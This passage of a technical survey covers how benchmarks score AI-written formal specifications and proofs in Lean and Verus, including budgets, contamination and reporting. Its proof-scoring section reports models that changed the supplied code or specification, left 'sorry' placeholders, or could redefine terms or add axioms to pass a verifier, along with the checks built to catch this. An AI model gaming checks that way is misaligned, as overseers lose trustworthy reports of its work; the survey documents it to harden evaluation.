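Some overlap in the code is expected, since the agent consulted popular community solutions when writing it and short programs for standard tasks tend to look alike. Overlap was much lower for the specifications and proofs, so most of that material was probably new. Contamination is therefore a greater concern for the code generation score than for the other two, as Xie and colleagues point out.

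Both teams also argue that remembering a solution could not have been enough, because models scored far lower on proofs than on code. This was reasonable when the best single-attempt proof scores were 11.2% on VERINA, from the specialised model Goedel Prover V2, and 13.82% on VeriContest. The argument does not cover the much higher scores that agents have reached since, and those agents may run on models trained after the benchmarks came out.

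Reference proofs help authors find errors, but once they are published, later models can learn them. Xie and colleagues explicitly offer VeriContest as training data. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* guards against this by replacing its CLEVER solutions in the public files with cryptographic hashes, short codes that reveal nothing about a solution but let anyone who later obtains it confirm that it is unchanged.

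## Score a generated specification

A correct specification may be written very differently from the reference. For a function that adds two integers x and y, CLEVER's reference requires that result − x − y = 0, whereas a model wrote result = x + y. The two are equivalent, so an evaluator has to compare what the specifications allow, not their wording. Running the verifier isn't enough, because any implementation can pass Dafny's check if the postcondition is "true", as Huang, Zhang and colleagues point out in *SpecRL* (2026).

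### Soundness and completeness

Ye and colleagues compare specifications by the programs they accept. A generated specification is sound if every program it accepts also meets the reference specification, and complete if it accepts every program that meets the reference specification.

Nobody can check every possible program, so the two properties are restated as claims about inputs and outputs. Below, x stands for the inputs and y for the output. P and Q are the reference precondition and postcondition, and P′ and Q′ are the generated ones. The symbol ⇒ means "implies" and ∧ means "and".

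| Claim | Formula | What disproves it |
|---|---|---|
| The precondition is sound | for all x: P(x) ⇒ P′(x) | a valid input that P′ rejects |
| The precondition is complete | for all x: P′(x) ⇒ P(x) | an invalid input that P′ accepts |
| The postcondition is sound | for all x, y: P(x) ∧ Q′(x, y) ⇒ Q(x, y) | a wrong output that Q′ accepts |
| The postcondition is complete | for all x, y: P(x) ∧ Q(x, y) ⇒ Q′(x, y) | a right output that Q′ rejects |

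A generated postcondition is sound if it implies the reference postcondition, but for preconditions the implication must go from the reference to the generated version. The direction reverses because loosening a postcondition permits more answers, so more programs satisfy the specification. Loosening a precondition permits more inputs, all of which a program must handle correctly, so fewer programs satisfy it.

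For example, the reference precondition of the function removeElement is that k is smaller than the size of the array. Suppose a model writes instead that k must be smaller than the size minus one. For the array 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, this excludes k = 4, the last position. A program that works for positions 0 to 3 but returns an empty array for position 4 would satisfy the generated specification, although it is wrong. The generated precondition is therefore unsound. A positive test with k = 4 would reveal this but one with k = 2 would not, so the tests need to include inputs at the edge of the permitted range.

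Suppose the model writes that k must be smaller than the size plus one, which allows k = 5. The postcondition would then require a four-element result that keeps all five elements before position 5. No program can do this, so the specification rejects even the reference program. The negative test with k = 5 shows that the precondition is incomplete.

A postcondition that doesn't require later elements to shift down is unsound, because for k = 2 it accepts the wrong output 1, 2, 4, 4. One that requires everything up to and including position k to stay unchanged is incomplete, because it rejects the right output, 1, 2, 4, 5, where the element at position 2 has changed from 3 to 4.

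A useless specification can still be sound or complete. A postcondition that rejects every output is sound, and one that accepts every output is complete. The reverse is true of preconditions, where accepting every input is sound and rejecting every input is complete. VERINA therefore gives credit for a whole specification only if the precondition and postcondition are each sound and complete.

The postcondition formulas use P, not P′, so they cover only inputs that are valid under the reference. A mistake in the generated precondition therefore doesn't also lower the postcondition's score.

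Ye and colleagues describe several mistakes by o4-mini, most of them involving edge cases. One task asks for the k most frequent numbers in a list, where k may be at most the number of distinct values. The generated specification required k to be strictly smaller, which rules out the list containing only 5 with k = 1. Another task adds two numbers stored as lists of digits in reverse order. The generated specification did not forbid leading zeros, so its postcondition accepts 2, 1, 0 (the number 012) as well as 2, 1.

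A single oversight can break both properties. One task asks for the smallest single-digit prime that divides n, or 0 if n is 0. The model wrote a postcondition that doesn't treat n = 0 separately. Since every prime divides 0, the postcondition rejects the right answer, 0, and accepts 2.

### The same words with other meanings

Papers define "sound" and "complete" differently. Xie and colleagues call a specification sound if every correct program satisfies it, and complete if every program that satisfies it is correct. VERINA uses the two terms the other way round. The benchmark *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) defines soundness as accepting no invalid input or output, which matches VERINA's definition for postconditions but not for preconditions.

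| Fault | VERINA | VeriContest | Verus-SpecGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precondition rejects a valid input | unsound | incomplete | incomplete |
| Precondition accepts an invalid input | incomplete | unsound | unsound |
| Postcondition accepts a wrong output | unsound | incomplete | unsound |
| Postcondition rejects a right output | incomplete | unsound | incomplete |

For example, Xie and colleagues report finding 60 "incomplete" postconditions, meaning ones that accept wrong outputs, which would be unsound in VERINA's terms. Comparing soundness scores across papers therefore requires knowing which of the four faults each score counts.

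### How VERINA reaches a verdict

VERINA's scoring program deals with each of the four claims separately:

1. A language model tries to prove the claim in Lean. If Lean accepts the proof, the claim holds.
2. If there is no proof, the program substitutes the values from each test for x and y. The reference's verdict on every test is already known, so the claim shrinks to simple questions, such as whether Q′ rejects the output 1, 2, 4, 4.
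3. Lean tries to answer each question by direct computation, which works for removeElement.
4. If that fails, usually because the specification contains a further "for all" or "there exists", a Lean tool called Plausible generates up to 1,000 sets of values for the remaining variables and looks for a counterexample. This is known as property-based testing.
5. The program repeats the procedure on the negation of the claim. If only one of the two versions gets a definite answer, that answer stands.

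Step 5 helps because random values can refute a general statement but not prove it. If the program can't prove or refute a claim directly, it may still find a counterexample to the claim's negation.

Each claim is proved, refuted by a counterexample, supported only by tests (which Ye and colleagues label "might hold"), or "unknown". They show the unknown results as an error bar, which runs from the score if all of them count as failures to the score if all count as successes.

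In practice, nearly all passes come from tests. When Ye and colleagues compared testing with proof, models could prove fewer than 4% of the generated specifications both sound and complete.

| Model that wrote the specifications | Passed by tests | Proved by o4-mini | Proved by Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 51.0% | 3.7% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 41.6% | 3.7% | 2.6% |

Whenever a proof succeeded, the tests gave the same result. Ye and colleagues also read 20 randomly chosen specifications that had passed the tests without a proof, and judged all 20 to be correct. This is good evidence for the tests, but the sample is small. If 14% of such passes were mistaken, about 5% of samples this size would still contain no mistakes.

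### What the unknown results hide

The detailed results for o3, the best model in VERINA's evaluation, show why a specification score needs more than one number.

| Claim about o3's specifications | Passed | Refuted | Unknown | Did not compile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precondition sound | 88.7% | 1.6% | 3.5% | 6.2% |
| Precondition complete | 82.0% | 9.6% | 2.1% | 6.2% |
| Postcondition sound | 60.2% | 1.8% | 14.9% | 23.1% |
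| Postcondition complete | 57.1% | 2.3% | 17.5% | 23.1% |

With one attempt per problem, o3 wrote a fully sound and complete specification 52.3% of the time. The tests found errors of meaning in at most 4.1% of its postconditions. Far more of them failed to compile or could not be evaluated by the scoring program. Training a model on Lean syntax might therefore raise this score considerably without improving its understanding of what programs should do.

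Wrong preconditions were mostly too permissive. The prompt may be partly responsible, since it told models to make the precondition "as permissive as possible".

Unknown results also count against stronger models. Among the postconditions that compiled, the program could not decide completeness for about 3% of GPT-4o-mini's but 29% of Claude Opus 4.0's. Ye and colleagues attribute such differences to capable models writing more complicated logic. In one case, o4-mini defined the length of the longest increasing subsequence with a statement about every possible list of integers, which testing a sample of lists cannot confirm.

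More random testing doesn't solve this problem. For o4-mini, raising the number of generated values from 10 to 1,000 cut the share of undecided specifications from 10.5% to 7.2%, and doubling it again made no difference. (The share is higher for postconditions alone, at 15.7% for soundness and 19.0% for completeness.)

An evaluator can at least record different outcomes separately. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026), a later scoring system for Lean specifications, stores each result with its denominator and the status of the evidence, so timeouts, missing dependencies and unsupported constructs don't count as zeros. It also reports separately whether the specification is formally valid, how closely it resembles the reference, whether it is equivalent to the reference, and how it behaves on examples.

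### Requiring a proof of equivalence

Thakur and colleagues don't accept tests as evidence. In CLEVER, the model writes a specification without seeing the reference, then gets the reference and must prove that the two are equivalent. For the addition problem, the theorem is:

for every program f: (for all x, y: reference(f, x, y)) ⇔ (for all x, y: generated(f, x, y))

The theorem means that any program that meets one specification on all inputs also meets the other. The left-to-right implication is completeness of the generated specification, and the right-to-left implication is soundness.

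The proof for addition has two directions. First, suppose f meets the reference, so f(x, y) − x − y = 0. Rearranging gives f(x, y) = x + y, which is the generated specification. Conversely, if f(x, y) = x + y, substituting this into the reference gives x + y − x − y = 0.

Equivalence was much harder to prove for nearly all the other problems. In the 2025 results, between 71% and 87% of the generated specifications compiled, but no system proved more than three of the 161 equivalent to the reference. The successful proofs were 16 to 45 lines long, and each system had only 600 seconds per problem, including the time to write the code and its proof.

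A low score on this test is hard to interpret, since the model may have written a wrong specification or failed to prove a right one. VERINA's figures suggest that failure to prove right specifications accounts for much of the low score. On VERINA, 51.0% of o4-mini's specifications passed the tests, but o4-mini could prove only 3.7% correct. On CLEVER, which uses different problems, it proved 1.2% correct.

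Proving equivalence may be easier now, since Serbanuta and colleagues' agents have proved every theorem in the Lean version of VeriContest. Those theorems concern code, not the equivalence of two specifications, but the result is a good reason to try equivalence proofs again with current systems. Evaluators should also ask for a proof that the specifications differ, so they can distinguish wrong specifications from unfinished proofs. If the reference specification contains an error, a generated specification proved equivalent to it has the same error.

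An advantage of CLEVER's theorem is that it compares whole specifications. VERINA compares preconditions and postconditions separately, so it can fail a specification that accepts exactly the right programs. Suppose a model gives removeElement no precondition, but begins the postcondition with "if k is smaller than the size of the array". A program meets this version exactly when it meets the reference, so an equivalence proof is possible. VERINA would still mark the precondition incomplete because it accepts k = 5. This strictness has some practical value, since other programmers read the precondition to learn which inputs they may use.

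Ye and colleagues object that CLEVER's method has little practical use, because a developer who already has a correct specification doesn't need another. The same objection applies to VERINA, which also has a reference specification for every problem. Both benchmarks include the reference to measure the model, not to reproduce a developer's situation.

VeriContest combines the two approaches. To score preconditions, Xie and colleagues have a language model write proofs of both implications, which Verus checks. They consider postconditions too complex for this, so they test them with Post2Exe. If the proof or the Post2Exe translation fails, human experts compare the specification with the reference. This avoids VERINA's unknown results, but scoring a new model the same way requires experts.

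### Tests taken from real mistakes

A test-based score depends heavily on the wrong answers in its tests. VERINA's come from altering correct outputs, and most of VeriContest's come from deliberately broken programs. Agarwal and colleagues instead collected mistakes that programmers had made. Their benchmark has 581 specification tasks for Verus, all based on Codeforces problems.

Codeforces lets participants "hack" each other's programs by submitting inputs designed to break them. The site's response to each hack shows what a correct specification should do.

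| Outcome of the hack | What a correct specification does |
|---|---|
| Codeforces rejects the input as invalid | the precondition rejects the input |
| Codeforces accepts the input as valid | the precondition accepts the input |
| The attacked program gives a right answer | the postcondition accepts the answer |
| The attacked program gives a wrong answer | the postcondition rejects the answer |

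The official Codeforces tests supply further valid inputs and right answers. The median problem has 97 valid inputs, 12 invalid inputs, 93 right answers and 29 wrong ones. Since Codeforces has already labelled every test, nobody has to write a reference specification.

For each test, the benchmark's software first uses Verus to try to prove that the specification accepts or rejects it. If Verus can't prove either, the software compiles the specification into Rust and runs it on the test. A specification succeeds only if it correctly accepts or rejects every test.

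Agarwal and colleagues then calculated what the scores would have been if they had used only the tests that a specification must accept.

| Model | Must-accept tests only | All tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |

GPT-5.3-Codex is 20 percentage points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro, but would have seemed almost as good without the tests that a specification must reject. For a task to divide numbers into pairs with no common factor, its specification required only that the two numbers not both be even, so it accepted the pair 3 and 6. Another task was to choose four sticks that form the best rectangle by a given formula. The specification checked that the sticks formed a rectangle but not that it was the best one.

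The set-up may have encouraged this kind of mistake. Each agent could check its work against three sample tests, but a correct specification must accept all three, so the tests could not reveal that a specification was too permissive.

Difficulty with the underlying problems doesn't fully explain these failures. Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3-Codex to write Python programs for 187 problems for which it had written faulty specifications, and it solved 153 of them (81.8%).

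It takes less work to score specifications by asking a language model whether they match the description. Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3-Codex judge its own specifications, excluding those that did not compile. It approved 49 (about a quarter) of the 191 that had failed at least one test and rejected 26 of the 336 that had passed every test. A model that misread the description while writing a specification may well misread it again while judging, so a different model might judge better, but the experiment didn't test this.

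Real mistakes make good tests of a specification, but passing them doesn't prove that the specification is correct. The method also requires specifications that the software can run. At least one model found a fully successful specification for 86% or more of the problems, so this restriction doesn't rule out most of them. It isn't clear whether the models or the restriction caused the failures on the rest.

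### Scoring without a reference or labelled tests

A developer who asks a model to specify new software has neither a reference nor a collection of hacks. Researchers have proposed comparing the generated specification with code or with another specification instead.

*VeriEquivBench* (2025) takes the first approach. Its equivalence score measures whether a specification and a program match exactly, which is stricter than the usual check that the program meets the specification. An earlier review of 50 expert-written Dafny examples from the work of Misu and colleagues had found that 10% lacked an adequate specification. The equivalence score revealed nine more examples with ambiguous specifications or faulty code, including a specification that did not require an array to keep its length.

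This score reveals a weak specification only if the code is right, since code and specification that share a mistake can match perfectly.

The other approach is to have a model formalise the description several times and trust the most common version. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) show how this can fail in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*. They asked Qwen3.6-Flash 30 times to specify a function that finds the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or returns −1 if there is none. The most common specification, which appeared eight times, allowed −1 for every list. The correct one appeared only five times. A program that returned −1 for the list 6, 0, 1, 2, 3 would satisfy the most common specification, although the right answer is 1.

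To address this, they make the model express the task in two different ways. They cut sampled specifications into fragments and build two small formal languages from them. The languages are designed so that the same specification has a different structure in each, which makes the model less likely to repeat a mistake. The model writes a specification in each language, and the method accepts the result only if an automatic solver proves the two equivalent.

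Dai and colleagues compared this method with voting and two others. The share of accepted specifications that were correct was 12.0% higher than with the best alternative on an extended version of HumanEval, and 42.9% higher on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems. On LiveCodeBench, the accepted specifications that allowed all the right answers also rejected 96.2% of buggy programs, compared with 78.3% for the best alternative. The researchers still needed known answers to measure these results. The method is a filter for choosing which specifications to trust, and an acceptance rate alone would not show how well a model writes them.

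Agreement is informative only if the two versions are independent. In *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026), one model turned the numerical entry criteria for clinical trials into a Dafny predicate, and another wrote code to apply the same criteria. When both models received the same facts, already extracted from the text, Dafny verified 50 of 52 cases on the first attempt. When each had to read the text itself, two copies of GPT-4.1 mini agreed on only 59.3% of the documents. In one case with a weaker model, the code passed only because it called the other model's predicate.

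The 59.3% doesn't measure only the models' reliability, since Maji told one to follow the wording literally and the other to infer what the authors meant. But the 50 out of 52 is a useful warning that two models sharing source material can agree almost every time without either having checked the other.

### Results from a description alone

The table gives the best published result on each benchmark when the model starts from an English description.

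| Benchmark | Best model | Score | Attempts allowed | How a specification passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA, 2025 | o3 | 52.3% | one | proof or tests |
| CLEVER, 2025 | GPT-4o with COPRA | 1.9% | repeated, within 600 seconds | proof of equivalence |
| VeriContest, May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 57.16% | one | proof, tests or expert review |
| Verus-SpecGym, May 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | agent with tools, $2.50 and 75 minutes | tests only |

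The two figures just above 50% are single-shot results, and o3's is from 2025. They aren't directly comparable, because o3 wrote Lean specifications for mostly short functions, while GPT-5.5 wrote Verus specifications for competition problems. On VeriContest, GPT-5.5 was far ahead of Claude Opus 4.7, which came second with 27.24%. Qwen 3.6 scored 0.40%, although it wrote correct code for 82.50% of the problems.

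Gemini 3.1 Pro, which appears in both 2026 evaluations, scored 22.56% on VeriContest with a single attempt and 77.8% on Verus-SpecGym as an agent. Both benchmarks use Verus and include Codeforces problems, so the tools and feedback probably explain much of the difference. Agarwal and colleagues gave their agents the Verus documentation, a worked example and a command that checked a draft against the sample tests. That support lets a model correct its syntax before submitting, which isn't possible with a single attempt. But the problems and scoring rules also differ, so the two results don't show how much the tools contributed.

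Agents still make mistakes on easy tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 90% of the problems in the lowest band of Codeforces difficulty ratings and 50% of those in the highest band, which has few problems.

Repeated runs can also give different results for the same problem. Agarwal and colleagues ran GPT-5.3-Codex three times on the whole benchmark, and its total scores were similar, at 57.8%, 55.9% and 56.6%. But it succeeded at least once on 75.6% of the problems and all three times on only 34.8%. A single success on a problem is therefore weak evidence that the model will specify it correctly the next time. A developer who can reliably recognise a good specification could gain a lot by generating several.

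## Score a generated proof and fix the budget

A proof generation task supplies the code and the specification, so the model only has to find an argument that the code meets the specification. For a loop, the argument usually needs an invariant, and for removeElement it needs facts about the library function that deletes an element, such as the length of its result and where each remaining element ends up. Models usually fail because they don't find the argument, but occasionally the benchmark's theorem is false.

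A verifier accepts or rejects a generated proof, but the result depends on what the model may change, and the percentage score depends on how long it may keep trying. Published proof scores on VERINA include 4.9% for o3 in 2025 and 99.5% for an open-weight model in November 2026, under very different budgets.

### What counts as a proof

A verifier checks whatever file it receives, so a model that can edit the whole file has easier ways to pass than writing a proof. Each rule below prevents one of these shortcuts.

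| Rule | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| The theorem statement and the code stay as supplied | proving an easier claim, or a claim about a different program |
| Every name in the statement keeps its meaning | redefining a term so that the same words claim less |
| No placeholders, such as "sorry" in Lean | leaving part of the proof unwritten |
| No axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones | assuming the result, or trusting a computation that Lean's kernel has not checked |
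| In Verus, no "assume" or "admit" | declaring a fact true without proving it |
| In Verus, no "external_body" or "assume_specification" | trusting what a function promises without checking its body |

Xie and colleagues told models to preserve the code and specification, but GPT-5.5 changed one or the other in 36.0% of its failed proofs on VeriContest, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 29.0%. Some of these changes may be accidental, because the model has to reproduce the whole Verus program with the proof added. VERINA reduces this risk with a template in which the model fills in only the imports, any auxiliary lemmas and the proof.

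A scorer has to check the definitions a theorem uses as well as its text, because a model can change what the theorem means by redefining a term. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) gives the example of IsGreatest, a term in Lean's mathematical library meaning that an element belongs to a set and that nothing in the set is larger. If a model redefines it to mean only that the element belongs to the set, the theorem looks the same but is much easier to prove. *EUREKA* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) guards against this with Comparator, a tool that rebuilds the original file separately and checks that the theorem and every definition it uses are unchanged.

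In Lean, the word "sorry" stands for a missing proof, and a file that contains it compiles with only a warning. Ye and colleagues told models not to use it and marked any proof containing it as wrong. Such placeholders still accounted for 48.5% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures and 28.3% of o4-mini's. An evaluator who checked only for compilation errors could have counted many of these failures as proofs.

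An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, so a model that could add one could assume the theorem. Lean's three standard axioms cover the equality of equivalent statements, the construction of quotients and choice. A single Lean command lists every axiom that a theorem depends on. The list also shows whether the proof uses the placeholder "sorry", which Lean records as an axiom, or "native_decide", which runs compiled code and accepts the result without a check by Lean's kernel, the small program that makes the final decision on whether a proof is valid.

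The axiom rule can change a score noticeably. Lwin tested agents on 100 tasks from VeriSoftBench, a benchmark of theorems from existing Lean projects. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5, solved all 100 under the benchmark's own rules but 89 under the strict axiom rule. Some lemmas in those projects already depend on placeholders or compiled code, and any proof that uses such a lemma depends on them too, so the 11 failures are not necessarily cases of the model cheating.

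The last safeguard is to check the finished proof again outside the model's workspace. Serbanuta and colleagues rechecked every proof from their main run in a clean copy of the project and counted any that did not pass as failures. They also note that anyone with Lean can recheck a Lean proof from the file, whereas a Verus pass is a solver's result that nobody can recheck outside Verus.

### Proved, disproved and unresolved

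Agents can now often disprove a false theorem, and some reports add these disproofs to the score. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) calls a task "resolved" if its system, EasyProver, proves either the theorem or its negation. EasyProver resolved 100% of the tasks on VERINA. The paper also reports that Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, proved 160 of the 189 theorems and resolved 183. Aristotle's proof score is therefore 84.7%, and counting disproofs gives a second useful figure, 96.8%.

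The figures for Aristotle also show that VERINA's 189 theorems were not the same in every evaluation. Aristotle must have disproved 23 of them, yet the EUREKA system later proved 188. Since Lean can't accept both a theorem and its negation, at least 22 of those 23 must have been stated differently in the later run. A proof score therefore needs to be reported with the benchmark version.

### What attempts and feedback add

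In VERINA's 2025 results, o3 had the best single-attempt score among general-purpose models, at 4.9%, and Goedel Prover V2 had the best among specialised provers, at 11.2%. Ye and colleagues then let models revise their proofs in response to Lean's error messages, and the best score after 64 rounds was 20.1%.

Even the prompt format can determine the score. With the standard prompt, Goedel Prover V2 and another specialised model, DeepSeek Prover V2, scored 0% because the software could not read their output. Ye and colleagues therefore used each model's own prompt template.

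More rounds give a model both more attempts and more information, and the effects of the two need separating. Ye and colleagues found that revision consistently did better than the same number of independent attempts. Xie and colleagues ran the same comparison on a representative sample of 200 VeriContest problems. GPT-5.5 proved 10.5% of them in one attempt and 20.5% in at least one of ten independent attempts. With up to ten rounds of repair, in which it received its failed proof and the error messages from Verus, it proved 48.5%, so most of the gain came from feedback.

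Feedback helps only if the model can use it. GLM-4.7-Flash, the weakest coder in the comparison, stayed at 2.5% through ten rounds of repair but reached 3.5% with independent attempts. The gain from repair also depends on how hard the problems are. With 64 rounds, o4-mini improved from 7.4% to 22.2% on the VERINA problems translated from Dafny, but only from 1.2% to 6.2% on the harder ones that students contributed.

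An elaborate agent can prove fewer problems than simple revision on the same budget. Ye and colleagues gave o4-mini 350,000 tokens per problem (a token is a word or part of one). It proved 14.3% of the problems by revising its proofs and 7.9% with the proof-search agent COPRA.

The agent software around a model can matter as much as the model. Lwin ran GPT-5.6 Sol in several agents on the 100 VeriSoftBench tasks, always at the same low effort setting, which limits how much a model reasons.

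| Agent software | Solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 67 | $45 |
| OpenCode with Lwin's Lean tools and reviewer | 70 | $33 |
| Codex | 93 | $69 |
| Codex with Lwin's Lean tools and reviewer | 100 | $62 |

Lwin developed the added tools, and the runs did not all use the same number of attempts, so the small differences mean little. The 26-task gap between OpenCode and Codex is harder to dismiss. Spending more did not always solve more tasks. With Claude Fable 5, Numina-Lean-Agent solved 86 tasks for $2,011, while plain Claude Code solved 96 for $157.

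### VERINA after 2025

By early 2026, agents had overtaken specialised provers on proof tasks. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* reports that, in preliminary trials on VERINA and CLEVER, agents built on Claude Code did substantially better than models trained for proving. The table gives later results that Ganguly, Singh and colleagues collected, along with their own. Goedel-Code-Prover is a model trained to break a theorem about code into smaller lemmas.

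| System | Budget per theorem | Proved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 128 independent attempts | 10.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 128 independent attempts | 19.6% |
| Goedel-Code-Prover | 32 attempts | 68.8% |
| EUREKA, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | one agent run | 89.4% |
| EUREKA, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | further runs from saved work | 99.5% |

EUREKA is a public proving service that uses an open-weights model with no special training for proofs. It proved all but one of the VERINA theorems and disproved the remaining one, which lacks a necessary precondition.

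The 89.4% is a first-attempt score, but one attempt is a whole agent conversation of up to 10,000 turns with no time limit, during which the model can test ideas in Lean as often as needed. The agent is also told that the theorem is provable and that it should continue until it has a proof. By contrast, o3's 4.9% comes from single answers with no access to Lean.

Ganguly and colleagues also show how the EUREKA score depends on the budget. A limit of ten cents per theorem would have been enough to prove 86% of VERINA, and a limit of 30 minutes would have been enough for 64%. The mean cost was 5.6 cents, including failed runs. This figure is an estimate, because the model ran on a university's computers and the researchers priced its tokens at the developer's off-peak rates. Even so, a curve of score against budget is more useful than a single percentage, because readers can look up the score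 for their own budget.

Separating the best provers now takes harder theorems about code than VERINA's. For the EasyProver paper, an AI agent wrote new theorems about Rust solutions to LeetCode problems, translated into Lean. EasyProver proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000, with a limit of 30 minutes per theorem. It proved 84.1% of the theorems about edge cases and 31.0% of those that state a full contract. Some of the unproved theorems may be false, since nobody had proofs of them in advance.

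### The Rust-Prover study

In October 2026, Serbanuta and colleagues tested their own verifier, Rust-Prover, on VeriContest and proved every theorem. The work had four steps.

1. They restated each Verus specification in Rust-Prover's format. A conversion program handled 768 and agents wrote the other 239.
2. They translated the code and the restated specification into Lean. Each loop became a recursive function, and any arithmetic that could overflow became an operation that can fail.
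3. They turned each specification into one or more theorems. Splitting some of the postconditions gave 1,325 theorems for 1,007 problems.
4. A fixed series of automatic proof steps ran on each theorem, and agents running Claude Opus 5.5 completed the proofs.

An agent had three hours and 40 official checks per theorem. Each check was a submission for acceptance, after which the agent saw any errors. Between submissions, it could run Lean freely on scratch copies. It could not change the theorem or the translated code, and Lean had to report that the proof depended on no axioms beyond the three standard ones.

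One problem is to reverse the digits of an integer, returning 0 if the result doesn't fit in 32 bits. The program repeatedly moves the last digit of one number to the end of another. Starting from 123 and 0, the pair becomes 12 and 3, then 1 and 32, then 0 and 321. The agent used the invariant that finishing the reversal from the current pair always gives the right answer. It proved this by induction, then dealt with the code outside the loop. The proof took about two minutes and three official checks. The benchmark's Verus proof uses essentially the same invariant, but the agent had not been shown it.

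The whole run took about 35 hours and cost $1,792.

| Per theorem | Median | 90th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 3.4 minutes | 8.4 minutes | 69.7 minutes |
| Cost | $1.20 | $2.40 | $5.67 |
| Official checks | 1 | 3 | 7 |

Lean accepted 71% of the proofs at the first official check, but the agent had usually run Lean many times before submitting, so this is not a pass@1 score. The figure is also a share of theorems, not of problems, and some problems have several theorems.

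The result depends on faithful translations. Serbanuta and colleagues ran 658 of the restated specifications against the benchmark's positive and negative tests, and all passed. Agents reviewed most of the others, but for 178 specifications that the tests couldn't cover, the researchers report checking only a sample of 40, and they found no errors. They also ran the translated code for 105 problems on 19,555 test cases, and every output matched the original program's. For 27 problems they had to adapt the code or specification first, for example by replacing text with lists of bytes. These checks are good evidence, though not proof, that the theorems are the right ones.

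### Model, effort and cost

Serbanuta and colleagues then gave ten of the theorems to nine models at five effort settings. Each model had one run per theorem, with up to ten official checks.

| Model | Proved at low effort | Medium | Maximum | Cost per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | $3.59–7.97 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | $1.20–3.57 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 10 | 10 | $2.21–2.99 |
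| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10 | 10 | 10 | $0.39–0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 9 | 10 | 10 | $0.94–2.56 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 9 | 10 | 10 | $1.00–1.32 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 8 | 10 | 10 | $0.44–1.04 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0 | 0 | 8 | $0.17–0.22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none proved |

Ten theorems are too few to rank the leading models, but the bottom rows show that tools don't make up for a weak model. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the same tools and feedback as the others and proved nothing in 43 attempts. Effort changed only the cost for the strongest models, but it determined whether GPT-6 Luna proved anything.

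A follow-up on ten of the most expensive theorems supports the same point. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave up on all ten within about two minutes each at low effort, but proved all ten at its two highest settings. Its score on these theorems could therefore have been 0% or 100%, depending on the effort setting.

Cheap models can also prove most of the theorems in the whole benchmark. In a second full run, GPT-6 Luna tried every theorem first and proved 1,146, and Opus 5.5 proved the remaining 179. The recorded cost fell by 64%, to $643, although some sessions have no recorded cost. The median time per proof rose from about 3 minutes to 32, partly because of interruptions and abandoned attempts.

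### From 13.82% to 100%

GPT-5.5's single-attempt score of 13.82% on VeriContest and the Rust-Prover result differ in model, number of attempts, tools, proof language and form of specification. To narrow down the causes of the difference in scores, Serbanuta and colleagues (who quote 13.95% for GPT-5.5, from an earlier version of VeriContest) gave Opus 5.5 the benchmark's original Verus task on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. The model got only the specification and the code, with no tools and no description. It had up to ten attempts and three hours per problem, and saw Verus's errors after each failed attempt.

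Opus 5.5 proved 18 of the 50 problems (36%) on the first attempt and 49 within ten attempts. The median cost was $0.92.

This rerun lets us compare models under similar conditions. GPT-5.5 proved 48.5% of a representative sample with ten rounds of repair, and Opus 5.5 proved 98% of a set chosen for its long proofs. A stronger model that receives error messages can therefore get close to 100% in Verus, with the original specifications and no other tools.

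| What changed | From | To | What the experiments show about its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Large, but the problems differ and Opus 5.5 may have seen the answers |
| Attempts with feedback | 1 | up to 40 | Large: from 36% to 98% for Opus 5.5 in Verus, with up to 10 |
| Tools and extra material | none | Lean runs, description, worked examples, other accepted proofs | Not isolated |
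| Proof language | Verus | Lean | Not isolated |
| Specifications | original | restated, often as several theorems | Not isolated |

The benchmark's Verus proofs have been public since May 2026 and Opus 5.5 is newer, so it could have learned some of them in training. No Lean proofs of these theorems existed before the main run, so in Lean the model could at most have reused a useful invariant from training. High scores in both languages make memorization unlikely to explain the whole improvement, but how much it contributed to the 36% is unknown.

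Isolating the last three changes would take further runs, such as Opus 5.5 in Verus with the same tools and examples, or in Lean without them. Lean isn't obviously easier than Verus, since Gemini 3 Flash did much worse in Lean on AlgoVeri's matched specifications. Opus 5.5's final score in Verus is already 98%, which leaves almost no room for a difference, so a comparison on these problems would have to use first-attempt scores or costs.

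The 100% also comes from a filtered set, since VeriContest contains only problems whose proofs its builders could finish in time. For comparison, EasyProver's score was 52.7% on new theorems that nobody had filtered that way, although its 30-minute limit was also much tighter.

### What to state with a proof score

A report of a proof score should give:

- the benchmark version, the verifier and its version, and any translation or restatement of the problems;
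- the validity rules, including the permitted axioms and how the evaluator confirmed that the theorem and code were unchanged;
- separate counts of theorems proved, disproved and unresolved, and whether the percentage refers to theorems or problems;
- the model, its effort setting and the agent software;
- the number of attempts, what counts as one, and whether the model could run the verifier between them;
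- everything else the model could see, such as the description, worked examples or other proofs;
- the time limit and the cost, including failed attempts;
- whether reference proofs were public before the model's release.

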